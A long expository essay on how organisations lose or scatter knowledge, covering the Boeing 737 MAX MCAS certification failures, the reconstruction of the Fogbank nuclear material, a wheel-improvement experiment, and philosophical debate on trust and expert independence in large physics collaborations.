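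Both ratings also depended on the pilots. Boeing assumed that a pilot would take one second to recognise the problem and three more to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would travel

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. A pilot who did nothing for just over nine seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. The assumed times came from FAA instructions to test pilots, who know which fault is coming and deliberately wait before correcting it. The reviewers found no study supporting them. They did find a NASA study in which working airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

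MCAS could also activate again a few seconds after the pilot used the electric trim switches. Boeing concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because it assumed the pilot would fully restore the trim each time. If the pilot reverses only 1.5 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, every cycle leaves the stabiliser another degree out of position, and after three cycles the aircraft is further out of trim than one full activation would have left it. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

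### Who knew what

The table draws on the House committee's timeline and the findings of the Joint Authorities Technical Review.

| Group | What they knew | When | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing's flight-control engineers | MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly | Some raised concerns in December 2015 and June 2016 | A full test of how an airline crew would cope with a false sensor reading and all its alarms |
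| Boeing's test pilots | A response slower than 10 seconds could be catastrophic | November 2012 | Evidence of how pilots who did not expect the fault would respond |
| Boeing's safety analysts | The high-speed version seemed acceptable if pilots reacted as assumed | Before March 2016 | An updated analysis of the low-speed version |
| FAA specialists | MCAS existed, as an addition to an older trim function | From early briefings onwards | The 2012 result and a clear account of the sensor inputs and limits |
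| Airlines | Pilots of the previous model would need no simulator training; according to Boeing, its staff had told customers about MCAS | Before the first crash | The 2012 result |
| Pilots | A general procedure for a stabiliser that moves on its own | Throughout | Any description of MCAS in their manuals before the first crash |

At about eight in the morning on 30 March 2016, Boeing's leaders approved the extension of MCAS to low speeds. At 11:16 the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 emailed an FAA official to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The official, unaware of the extension, agreed. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew of it, and a jury acquitted him of fraud charges in 2022. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the extension, so the FAA's specialists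 could not have learned of it from those plans either.

The chief project engineer, who approved the extension, told the committee's staff that he had not known MCAS relied on a single sensor or could activate repeatedly.

The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised that the stabiliser was moving on its own and told them to cut its electrical power, which let them fly safely to Jakarta. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the stabiliser's movement and the switches used to stop it, so the next crew did not know how the problem had been solved.

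Of these facts, the 2012 simulator result is the most likely to have exposed the danger if it had reached one more group. If Boeing had given it to the FAA's specialists, they would have had good reason to treat an unwanted activation of MCAS as potentially catastrophic. To apply the rule against single failures, they would then have had to ask what could trigger MCAS, and the answer was one sensor.

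The result circulated within Boeing. Engineers entered it in an internal requirements document in July 2015 and repeated it in six updates. But the same entry gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, and the company designed for the typical pilot. The result needed to reach someone responsible for considering pilots who react more slowly.

Telling pilots about MCAS would probably have done less. Boeing described it in a message to airlines on 10 November 2018, four months before the Ethiopian crash. The preliminary investigation indicated that the crew cut power to the stabiliser but could not turn it back by hand at the speed they were flying.

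### Why nobody put the facts together

As is usual for complex systems, different specialists understood the sensor, the software and the crew's procedures involved in MCAS. The danger came from how these affected one another, and several features of the certification process kept people from examining those interactions.

Rules for updated aircraft require a manufacturer to examine each change and the areas it affects. The angle-of-attack sensors affected MCAS, but they were the same as on the previous 737 and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require the manufacturer to examine them. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended adding "areas affecting a change" to the rules.

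Boeing had also analysed combinations of failures across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, it considered only the worst case, in which one sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings. Boeing had already rated that case as catastrophic, so the analysts did not revisit it when MCAS was added. As a result, the analysis did not cover what a single false reading could now do. The analysts also did not update the main safety assessment for the low-speed version of MCAS, because Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case.

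Boeing engineers' confidence came partly from experience. They did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already had a function of that name. Downer's argument about airliner safety relies heavily on this kind of resemblance. Here the resemblance misled the engineers, because the MAX's version used only one sensor at a time, while the tanker's compared two, according to the US Air Force.

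Much of the job of considering the aircraft as a whole fell to Boeing's chief pilot and test pilots. Each engineering team assessed the safety of its own system, and the reviewers could not identify an independent safety group that coordinated these assessments. The FAA was poorly equipped to coordinate them. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 people, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation that made certification decisions on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first kept responsibility for reviewing the MCAS safety documents, then handed it to Boeing. The reviewers believed that the design would probably have been safer if the FAA had stayed involved.

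### Where the inquiries disagree

All the major inquiries found fault with the design of MCAS and the assumptions about pilots. They disagree more about motive and about how much blame the crews and airlines deserve.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review mostly describes a failure of communication. The FAA was "not completely unaware of MCAS", but Boeing had spread the information among many documents and unconnected groups, so its importance was hard to recognise. The reviewers also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf.

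The House committee also saw deliberate effort. According to minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to "greater certification and training impact". Staff agreed to use the name internally and describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moved the stabiliser. Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737 because it would have raised costs. In a letter to the committee, the company denied hiding anything and said its employees had repeatedly named MCAS to regulators and customers and called it new. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed MCAS's existence and that it was technically part of speed trim. It was less sure whether the missing pages in the manuals resulted from deception or poor judgment.

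Given the minutes, it is hard to believe that the information became scattered purely by accident. But they do not show that anyone at the meeting knew MCAS was dangerous, and in 2013 it was still the milder version. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

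The committee and the reviewers also differed on whether the aircraft met the rules. Boeing and the FAA suggested that it did, and the committee concluded that rules allowing such an aircraft must be defective. The reviewers agreed that compliance does not guarantee safety, but they could not see how Boeing had shown compliance with some of the rules, including one on automatic flight guidance.

The NTSB concentrated on the pilots' workload. In September 2019 it recommended better flight testing of systems like MCAS (Insurance Journal, 2019). It found that Boeing had tested unwanted stabiliser movement in a simulator without also simulating the sensor fault that would cause it. In the accidents, that fault also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, and alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. The test pilots did not have to identify the stabiliser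 movement while dealing with these other warnings.

Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash listed several contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, its absence from the manuals, a wrongly calibrated replacement sensor, the incomplete log entry and weaknesses in how the crew handled the emergency. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, named the repeated MCAS commands as the most probable cause and attributed the bad sensor data to electrical faults. The NTSB disagreed about the sensor, which it thought had most likely been hit by a bird, and complained that the report included too little about the crew's performance. France's BEA made a similar complaint about the crew. MCAS was still a problem despite these other factors, because bird strikes, calibration errors and electrical faults all happen to sensors and the design had to withstand them.

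### Perrow's normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the partial meltdown of the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems, however well people run them. The interactions in these systems are complex, meaning that parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack in which to intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because they arise from the nature of the system, though they may be rare.

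What happened in the cockpits fits his description. A fault in one small sensor produced several apparently unrelated problems, and the crews had minutes to find the connection. The Joint Authorities Technical Review took a similar view. It said that an aircraft alone may be only "complicated", with effects in proportion to their causes, but that an aircraft with its crew is "complex", because small causes can then have very large effects. It doubted that methods suited to complicated systems were adequate for complex ones.

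Perrow's theory explains the design failure less well. He distinguished system accidents, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated, from component failures, whose effects follow an expected path. Here the path was short: a false sensor reading activated MCAS, which pushed the nose down. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA raised the first step, asking colleagues by email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

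The remedy was also ordinary. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. Boeing's revised software compares both sensors and does not activate MCAS if they disagree. MCAS now acts only once for each high reading, and the pilot can always overcome it by pulling on the column. Boeing could have made these changes before the first delivery, so the accidents look like avoidable organisational failures.

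A defender of Perrow could reply that an airliner contains thousands of such paths, and that any organisation will eventually overlook one. That may be true, but expecting some accident to happen does not excuse this one. Perrow's warning that safety devices can create new interactions applies more directly. Boeing added MCAS to satisfy a rule about safe handling, and in doing so created a way for a sensor fault to crash the aircraft.

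### What changed

The FAA cleared the MAX to fly again in November 2020, with revised software and new simulator training for pilots. The next month Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, with penalties for knowingly failing to do so. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it can delegate approval of that feature. It must also approve each company engineer who acts on its behalf, and it can fine company supervisors who interfere with these engineers' work.

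The first two requirements address the failure over MCAS most directly. Under them, Boeing would have had to disclose the function's details, and the FAA would have had to examine the four-second assumption before letting Boeing approve the design.

The FAA took longer to revise its central rule on system safety. An industry working group had recommended the revision in 2001, the Joint Authorities Technical Review urged the FAA to speed it up in 2019, and the FAA completed it in 2024. In February 2024, an expert panel that Congress had called for in the 2020 act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had given managers fewer chances to interfere with the Boeing engineers who act on the FAA's behalf, but that managers could still retaliate against those engineers through pay and layoffs.

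The FAA still delegates some certification work to Boeing. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's authority for three years from June. That September it began letting Boeing issue final safety certificates for some newly built MAX aircraft again, a task the FAA had taken over in 2019. Boeing and FAA inspectors were to issue the certificates in alternating weeks.

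## Fogbank: a material its makers could no longer make

Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in the W76, a nuclear warhead that the US Navy carries on submarine-launched missiles. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it during the 1980s, then stopped, and the government dismantled the production facility. In 2000 the United States set out to make Fogbank again, because it needed more to refurbish the W76 so that the warheads would last for decades longer. By then most of the people it needed to ask how had gone, whereas the people who knew the facts that would have exposed the danger of MCAS still worked at Boeing, where a colleague or regulator could have asked them. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the warheads, took until 2008 to produce Fogbank.

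### What was missing in 2000

According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, NNSA had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew how to make the material had retired or left. The only old equipment that remained was a small pilot plant for making test quantities.

NNSA recognised this at the start and ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant in March 2005, leaving two years to relearn the process before full production. Meanwhile, staff would practise on the pilot plant and develop a substitute that was easier to make.

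The new plant, the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late. The contractor had underestimated the preparations and disagreed with NNSA over which safety rules applied. Work at the pilot plant lapsed after NNSA moved the money to other weapons in 2003. It resumed in 2004, and the staff learned from it that certain techniques strongly affected the product's quality, but they did less of this work than they had planned.

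NNSA had shelved the substitute early on, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again. Yet in its own review of an earlier warhead programme, it had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. The Navy also preferred Fogbank because it had a record in nuclear tests, while computer models could not yet show that a substitute would behave the same way. John Downer's argument about airliners supports preferring a proven design in this way. But the tests had used Fogbank from the old plant, and nobody knew how closely the new plant's product would match it.

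In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches. It launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue" but still completed the first refurbished warhead a year late, in September 2008. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Of this, $22 million went to fixing Fogbank production and $23 million to reviving the substitute. The other $24 million kept Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles the warheads, on standby, partly so that its technicians would not lose their skills.

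The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington group that favours arms reduction, argued in August 2009 that NNSA's poor planning and management did at least as much harm as the lack of trained staff. The audit supports this, since it found that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the whole programme. But NNSA needed two years of trial production because it no longer knew how to make the material reliably. Even with better management, the engineers would have had to relearn the process, though they would have had more time to do so.

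### An impurity that nobody had controlled

Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons design laboratory, explained the production failure in its own journal in 2009. The defence news site TWZ summarises the account in *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. Staff had reconstructed the process from historical records and built a plant that met modern health and safety rules. The new plant made a purer material than the old one, but it was not good enough.

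The old purification step had left behind a small amount of an impurity that a later step depended on. The original makers had never documented this dependence, tested for it or controlled it. Los Alamos reported that the original makers had recorded production failures similar to the new team's, which suggests that they had not known the cause either. Once the new engineers found the cause, they worked out how much of the impurity the process required, added it deliberately and monitored the amount.

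The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints answers in which NNSA denied ever losing the recipe and said that any new plant for a complex material runs into such trouble. The agency conceded that the departure of experienced staff had complicated the work.

The agency and its auditors can both be largely right, because having a recipe is different from being able to make the material from it. The new team could follow the written process and still get a bad batch. NNSA's answer is less convincing as a defence of its records, which omitted something the process depended on. The agency also claimed that the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original. Outsiders cannot check this, but the new makers certainly understood the impurity better than the old ones did.

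### What people know but have not written down

Tacit knowledge is skill that its holders use but have not written down and often cannot. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall to one side steers towards that side, and for a given angle of lean, the sharpness of the turn needed to recover is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow this rule without having heard of it, and memorising it does not teach a beginner to ride.

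Scientists depend on such skills too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded using published papers alone. Every successful group had been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser of that type.

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, applied the idea to nuclear weapons. They interviewed designers from the American laboratories Los Alamos and Livermore and Britain's Aldermaston, and concluded that weapon design depends on judgment that newcomers learn by working with experienced people. If design work stopped and the last designers retired without training successors, nuclear weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. A state that wanted them again could start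 from documents, but much of its work would resemble inventing them a second time.

Part of their evidence is that the first designers badly misjudged the job. In their article for The Independent, they recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos in the 1940s because designing the bomb would be too easy. The physicists thought producing the nuclear material would be the hard part. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

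Fogbank is a smaller test of the argument, because it concerns making one material and the laboratories never stopped work on weapons altogether. NNSA did lose an ability because of the break in production, and documents could not restore it. Work at the pilot plant showed that certain techniques affect quality, which a former operator would probably have known from practice. (Programmers who leave their coding to AI may lose skills in a similar way.) But NNSA regained the ability in about eight years, even though it gave the work low priority for several of them. *Curating the Stockpile*, a post by the disarmament group Nuclear Watch New Mexico, concludes from this that the problem needed only a little emphasis.

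That matters for anyone who hopes that lost knowledge will make disarmament permanent. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons programme, which also involves unravelling its materials and institutions. After Fogbank, that view seems safer than relying on lost knowledge alone, at least for a rich state that keeps its laboratories.

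The idea of tacit knowledge also has critics, some of whom think it makes ordinary practical skill sound mysterious. It can be too easy an explanation, because people can blame a missing knack whenever someone follows instructions and fails. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition by Spinardi and MacKenzie that covers both knowledge nobody has put into words and knowledge that perhaps nobody could. A manager can deal with the first kind by asking an operator to write down a setting, but the second may take years of apprenticeship. The impurity fits neither kind, because no operator had a feel for how much of it to leave in, as far as the Los Alamos account shows, and chemists found the answer by analysis and wrote it down.

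### A wheel that improved without its makers understanding it

So for years Y-12 made a material that worked, though apparently no one there knew one of the reasons it did. Some anthropologists think much of human technology developed this way. In their view, a good hunting bow is too complicated for any one person to have worked out. Each generation copied the bows that shot best and kept the occasional improvement, whether or not anyone could explain it.

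In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested this with 140 students in France. The experiment used a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a one-metre sloping track. Each spoke carried a weight that the student could set in any of 12 positions, giving 20,736 (12⁴) possible wheels. The wheel's speed depends on two things, according to CNRS, the French national research organisation. Weights closer to the axle make the wheel easier to spin, and a higher centre of mass at the start makes it accelerate faster.

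The students worked in chains of five. Each had five attempts to make the wheel faster, then passed the last two arrangements and their speeds to the next student. Everyone's pay depended partly on how well the next student did, so nobody had a reason to pass on a poor wheel. In 14 chains the students passed on only this information, while in the other 14 they also wrote down a theory of how the wheel worked.

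To measure how well each student understood the wheel, the researchers then showed them ten pairs of wheels and asked them to predict which, if either, would reach the bottom first. Five pairs tested the effect of moving the weights in or out, and five tested the position of the centre of mass.

In the chains without theories, the wheel's average speed on the first student's last attempt was 123.6 metres per hour, a descent of about 29 seconds. After five students it was 145.7 metres per hour, or just under 25 seconds, and the best possible wheel would have taken about 23. The last students had inherited a faster wheel but understood it no better than the first students did. The average score for understanding was 4.60 out of 10 at the start of the chain and 4.47 at the end.

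Passing on theories did not make the wheels improve faster, because most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who inherited one, only six received a theory that covered both the distribution of weight and the centre of mass, and 18 received one that mentioned neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor did better on questions about that factor but worse on questions about the other. They mostly tried wheels that fitted the theory, so they had little chance to see the other factor's effect.

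There are several reasons for caution about the result. The students did not search blindly, since many placed the weights where a good intuition about acceleration would suggest. A test of ten predictions may miss that sort of practical grasp. The measurement was also imprecise. The researchers estimated that understanding changed by somewhere between −0.34 and +0.25 points from one student to the next, with 95 percent confidence. Over the four handovers in a chain, the upper figure would add up to a gain of

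4 × 0.25 = 1 point,

so the experiment cannot rule out a modest improvement. François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the study in 2021 and reported that understanding did increase as the device improved. The original result therefore supports the claim that people *can* improve a device without understanding it better, but is weak evidence that they usually do.

Real technology also seldom gives such good feedback. Each run of the wheel took about half a minute and produced an exact speed, and a bad wheel harmed nobody. An airliner's worst failures are too rare for engineers to compare designs this way. Trial and selection can replace understanding only where differences between designs show up quickly enough to guide the selection.

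### Lost knowledge and knowledge that nobody had

Fogbank is a counterexample to the assumption, sometimes made by defenders of ordinary technology, that someone understands each part of anything that works. It is a more direct one than the wheel, whose physics the researchers understood. The old plant's staff could make the material, and each may have believed that a colleague understood the rest, but as far as the public record shows, none of them could have said what would happen if the purification improved. Unlike doctors who prescribe lithium, who know they lack a full explanation, Fogbank's makers did not know what they were missing. The gap did no obvious harm until someone built a plant with better purification.

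The NNSA engineers thus lacked two kinds of knowledge. People had once held the first kind, and the engineers could recover it from old records, retired staff or practice. The second was the role of the impurity, which nobody had known, so the engineers had to discover it by research. A complete archive would not have contained it, and a retired operator could have helped only by insisting that the new plant copy the old process exactly, including steps that seemed pointless or dirty.

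*You can't download a brain* (Gibson, 2023) describes how Los Alamos now records video interviews with its specialists to preserve technical knowledge. These interviews can save much of what would otherwise be lost when specialists retire, although a skill that someone cannot put into words is better taught to an apprentice. Neither method preserves what the specialists never knew. Keeping samples of the old ingredients and product would help more with that, because a later team could compare them with its own.

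It is hard to predict which problem will arise when a dormant process is restarted. TWZ reports that in March 2020 Allison Bawden, a director at the Government Accountability Office, cited Fogbank when she warned Congress about future weapons that will need explosives NNSA has not produced at scale since 1993. Before restarting production, NNSA can check whether it still has the instructions and people who have used them, but it may have to make a trial batch to learn whether the old process also relied on something nobody had noticed.

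## A physics paper with 99 authors: knowing what one cannot check

The staff who made Fogbank may each have assumed that a colleague understood the steps they did not. Scientists make a similar assumption whenever they use someone else's result, and often they have no practical way to check it. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig asked whether a person in that position still knows the result. His main example was a three-and-a-half-page particle-physics paper with 99 authors.

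### How the authors got their numbers

The 1983 paper reported how often photons striking protons produce charmed particles, which contain a charm quark and decay almost at once. William Bugg, one of the authors, described the work to Hardwig. The team spent about 50 person-years making equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford. About 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The authors split into five regional groups to analyze it. They looked through 2.5 million photographs of particle tracks, measured 300,000 promising events and found 47 that involved charm. One group of 40 physicists and technicians did about a third of the analysis in 60 person-years. If the other groups worked at the same pace, the whole experiment took about 280 person-years.

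According to Bugg, many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. A few people wrote the draft, and the team then met to argue over the analysis and how to present it. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it. Most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have designed and maintained the equipment. Bugg also expected someone to find a better technique within three years, so a physicist who spent a lifetime doing all the work alone would have produced an obsolete result.

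### Why Hardwig thinks deferring can be rational

Hardwig begins with a simpler case, in which a researcher has good evidence that laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy, does not work. Her neighbour has never seen the studies but has good reason to think that she carried out the research properly. Hardwig argues that this gives the neighbour a good reason to believe that laetrile does not work, though an odd one, because it is not evidence about laetrile. The case against the drug gets no stronger when the neighbour hears of her work. Someone must also have done the research, because a chain of people who all rely on one another provides no evidence about the drug.

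The neighbour may be unable to repeat the research, judge its quality or even follow it, but Hardwig thinks the neighbour's belief can still be rational. Hardwig himself believed the theory of relativity, though he had struggled so badly with calculus that he doubted he could ever obtain the evidence for it. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person would have to take a larger share of its knowledge on trust.

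Kant advised people to think for themselves, which Hardwig calls a romantic ideal. A person can study one subject in depth and stop relying on its experts, but someone who tried this with every subject would have time only for crude inquiries and would end up with worse beliefs. Asking a second expert about the first only adds another expert to rely on. A layperson may think of a serious objection, but it takes an expert to tell whether it is any good. Hardwig concludes that a layperson who accepts that someone is an expert should normally let the expert's judgment overrule her own, unless she has reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. When experts disagree, as patients sometimes find, she may have to suspend judgment.

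Scientists, like laypeople, rely on things they cannot check, even in much of their own work. In the charm experiment, the chain of reliance might run as follows. One physicist counts the charm events in the photographs. A second, who knows what share the search misses, uses that count to estimate the true number. A third has measured how many photons entered the apparatus. A fourth combines the estimate with the photon count to calculate how often charm production occurs, and a fifth reads the figure in the journal. The fourth physicist has seen neither the photographs nor the beam measurements. Does he, or anyone else, know that the figure is right?

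Hardwig sees two acceptable answers. One is that a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that the group knows the figure although no member does, so the physicists can say "we know" but not "I know". Someone could also deny that anybody knows the figure, but they would then have to say the same about most of modern science.

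In "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991), Hardwig argued that a scientist who relies on a colleague has to trust that the colleague is honest, competent, careful and realistic about what he or she does not know. He considered all of these part of the colleague's character. Others hoped that self-interest would be enough. Miller and Freiman, in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, describe a 1987 model that treats science as a repeated game, in which researchers keep cooperating with reliable colleagues and punish unreliable ones. But some exchanges happen only once, a researcher may never discover that a colleague misled her, and a graduate student can do little to punish a professor. Hardwig added that institutions often fail to punish fraud effectively. If so, science depends on many people being honest when they could get away with lying.

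### Whether the authors know, or only the group

Several philosophers, including Alvin Goldman and Elizabeth Fricker, think that Hardwig underrates the evidence individuals have. A physicist who has not seen the photographs may still have evidence about the people who examined them. She may know that they have been right before, that they have nothing to gain by lying, or that another group got the same answer. Miller and Freiman report that researchers in one interdisciplinary team gathered such evidence by questioning collaborators about their work and judging them by how well they explained it. The sociologist Harry Collins, whose study of laser builders was discussed earlier, found that experimenters who had doubts wanted to see for themselves that their peers had the necessary skill.

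Boaz Miller defends Hardwig by comparing two cases. In both, a scientist accepts a colleague's claim on the same evidence of the colleague's reliability, but the colleague's data are sound in the first case and defective in the second. The scientist gains knowledge only in the first case. Miller infers that the colleague must hold part of the evidence that justifies the scientist's belief.

This inference is open to doubt. A person who reads a working thermometer learns the temperature, while someone who reads a broken one that happens to be right does not, even if both had equally good reason to trust the instrument. The thermometer makes the difference, but this does not show that the thermometer has the evidence. Miller's comparison does show that what a scientist knows depends on whether others did their work properly, which is much of what Hardwig wanted to establish.

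In *Believing on Trust*, Kappel (2014) develops an account on which trust itself can ground knowledge. This fits reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it is reliable, even when the believer cannot say how that process works. On that view, the physicist who uses a colleague's count can know the result if the team produces and passes on counts reliably. But she still has the practical problem of finding out whether it does.

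Other philosophers attribute the knowledge to the group. K. Brad Wray argues that a research team can know things its members cannot, because each contributes one piece, but he does not extend this to science as a whole. Alexander Bird does, because every scientist relies on other people's theories, instruments and software. Karin Knorr-Cetina, a sociologist who studied physicists at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, found that they directed their trust at "the experiment", by which they meant the people, equipment and procedures together.

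Ludwig, in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?*, thinks that such arguments prove too little. Four people may pull a car out of a ditch when none of them could move it alone, but this doesn't require a fifth agent called "the group". Ludwig holds that the same is true when people solve a problem together. His view has the advantage of simplicity. It also keeps attention on which members did what, and someone would have to ask those members if the answer looked wrong.

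### When a group understands

A physicist can accept a number from a colleague without knowing how to explain it, so a group may know a result but not understand it. Kenneth Boyd argues in *Group Understanding* that a group can nevertheless understand something that no member fully grasps.

Boyd first rejects the idea that a group understands something whenever most of its members do. He imagines two historians who each know one cause of the fall of Rome. One blames invasions and the other corruption, and each rejects the other's explanation, although in the story both causes were at work and either would have been enough. Each historian understands something about the fall, but together they cannot give a consistent account of it.

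Boyd thinks a group itself grasps an explanation when the facts and reasons are present somewhere in the group and its members rely on one another, knowing that they share a goal they could not reach alone. He compares two car repair shops with equally skilled specialists. A car arrives with an odd noise caused by its brakes and wheel alignment acting together. In the first shop, the specialists trust one another and talk, so they can find the cause and explain it to the owner. In the second, they work separately and keep repeating one another's checks. They may get rid of the noise without anyone finding out why it occurred.

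A critic could say that the first shop only *produces* understanding. Boyd answers that no single mechanic there understands the whole repair, so if anything does, it must be the group. His answer assumes that a complete understanding exists, but there may be only several partial ones and a good habit of combining them. Still, the mechanics in the first shop can together explain the noise and say what would stop it, so it seems reasonable to say that the shop understands it.

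The Boeing 737 MAX case suggests that Boyd's conditions are too weak. Boeing's teams relied on one another, shared a goal, and between them knew the facts about MCAS, but they did not put those facts together before the first crash. A group can understand how parts interact only if some of its members work out the interaction. Boyd also treats repeated checking as a sign of the bad shop, but physicists constantly check one another's work. The bad shop's real failing is that its mechanics do not talk to each other.

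### Should experts judge independently?

Finnur Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020) that even if laypeople should defer to experts, there is always some value in experts not deferring to one another. He distinguishes what an expert believes from what she accepts in her role as an expert. A doctor who gives a second opinion may privately be swayed by the first doctor's diagnosis, but the patient wants to know what the second doctor concludes from the symptoms and test results alone. Experts may still influence one another with evidence and arguments, but Dellsén wants them to avoid accepting a claim simply because a colleague accepts it.

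He does not claim that this makes any individual expert more reliable. It makes their agreement more informative, and he offers a proof. By Bayes's theorem, the probability that a claim is true, given that all the experts in a group accept it, is

P(true | all accept) = P(true) × P(all accept | true) / P(all accept).

Dellsén compares two groups of experts, one more independent than the other, and makes two assumptions. Each expert in one group has a counterpart in the other who is equally likely to accept the claim, and the two groups are equally likely to accept it unanimously if it is true. Experts who copy one another agree more often, so the less independent group has a larger P(all accept). Everything else on the right-hand side is the same for both groups, so agreement in the less independent group is weaker evidence for the claim.

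Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, objects that the second assumption determines the conclusion. Experts who copy one another agree more often in general, but under Dellsén's assumption they can agree more often only on false claims. Suppose two pairs of experts consider 100 claims, half of them true, and each expert accepts 50.

| Pair of experts | Claims both accept | True claims among them | Share that are true |
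|---|---|---|---|
| More independent | 40 | 36 | 90% |
| Less independent, on Dellsén's assumption | 45 | 36 | 80% |
| Less independent, if both pairs agree on equally many false claims | 45 | 41 | 91% |

In the last row, the five extra agreements are all on true claims, and the less independent pair does slightly better. Dellsén also shows that his conclusion still holds if the less independent group is somewhat more likely to agree on the truth, as long as the difference in independence is large enough. In this example, the less independent pair could agree on up to 40 true claims and still do worse. But the number of extra agreements that will be true depends on how the experts reason, so it can't be worked out from the probabilities alone.

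Wright still values autonomy, but for a different reason. When one expert accepts a claim on another's word, the group loses any objections her own training might have led her to raise. This matters only if the experts know different things, since ten identical experts judging separately are like one person checking the same evidence ten times. Wright also points out that if one expert convinces another with a good argument, their verdicts become less independent statistically, although both are still thinking for themselves. His account is more useful to anyone organising a large project, because it gives a reason to choose people and methods that are likely to fail in different ways.

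### Five thousand authors and two detectors

Some physics papers now have far more authors than the 99 in Hardwig's example. In 2015 ATLAS and CMS, the two largest collaborations at CERN, published a joint measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson, a particle they had discovered in 2012. The paper listed more than 5,000 authors, whose names filled most of its pages. Each collaboration normally lists all its qualified members on every paper, including those who built or ran equipment but took no part in the analysis.

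*Combined Measurement of the Higgs Boson Mass in pp Collisions* (2015) gives the mass as 125.09 GeV, about 133 times that of a proton, with an uncertainty of 0.24 GeV. Physicists never see a Higgs boson directly, so they calculate its mass from the particles it decays into. One method uses pairs of photons. It gave each experiment several hundred Higgs decays, mixed in with far more photon pairs from other processes. The other method uses groups of four electrons or muons, and yielded only a few tens of decays but with little else mixed in.

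To extract the mass, the physicists had to adjust about 300 other quantities in their calculation. Roughly 100 described the unwanted photon pairs. Most of the rest stood for possible errors, such as a mistake about how much material photons pass through before the detector measures their energy. The authors' understanding of their result is divided, in that the specialist who can explain that error may know little about how the calculation treats muons.

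The collaborations make up for this with several checks. Before either submits a paper, a small committee of members from outside the analysis team questions the team, and then the whole collaboration can comment on the draft. Most members cannot redo the analysis, but a calorimeter expert may notice that the team has misused a calibration. This is close to what Wright recommends, since the reviewers bring different knowledge to the same result.

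Physicists have to choose which collisions to keep, and if they can see how each choice affects the result, they may favour the choices that give the answer they hope for. Blinded analysis guards against this subtler problem. Suppose there is no new particle and each way of selecting the data has a 5 percent chance of producing a misleading bump. With 20 independent ways, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Real selections overlap, which lowers the figure. For the 2012 discovery, CMS physicists therefore decided how to select that year's data before looking at the mass range where they expected the particle.

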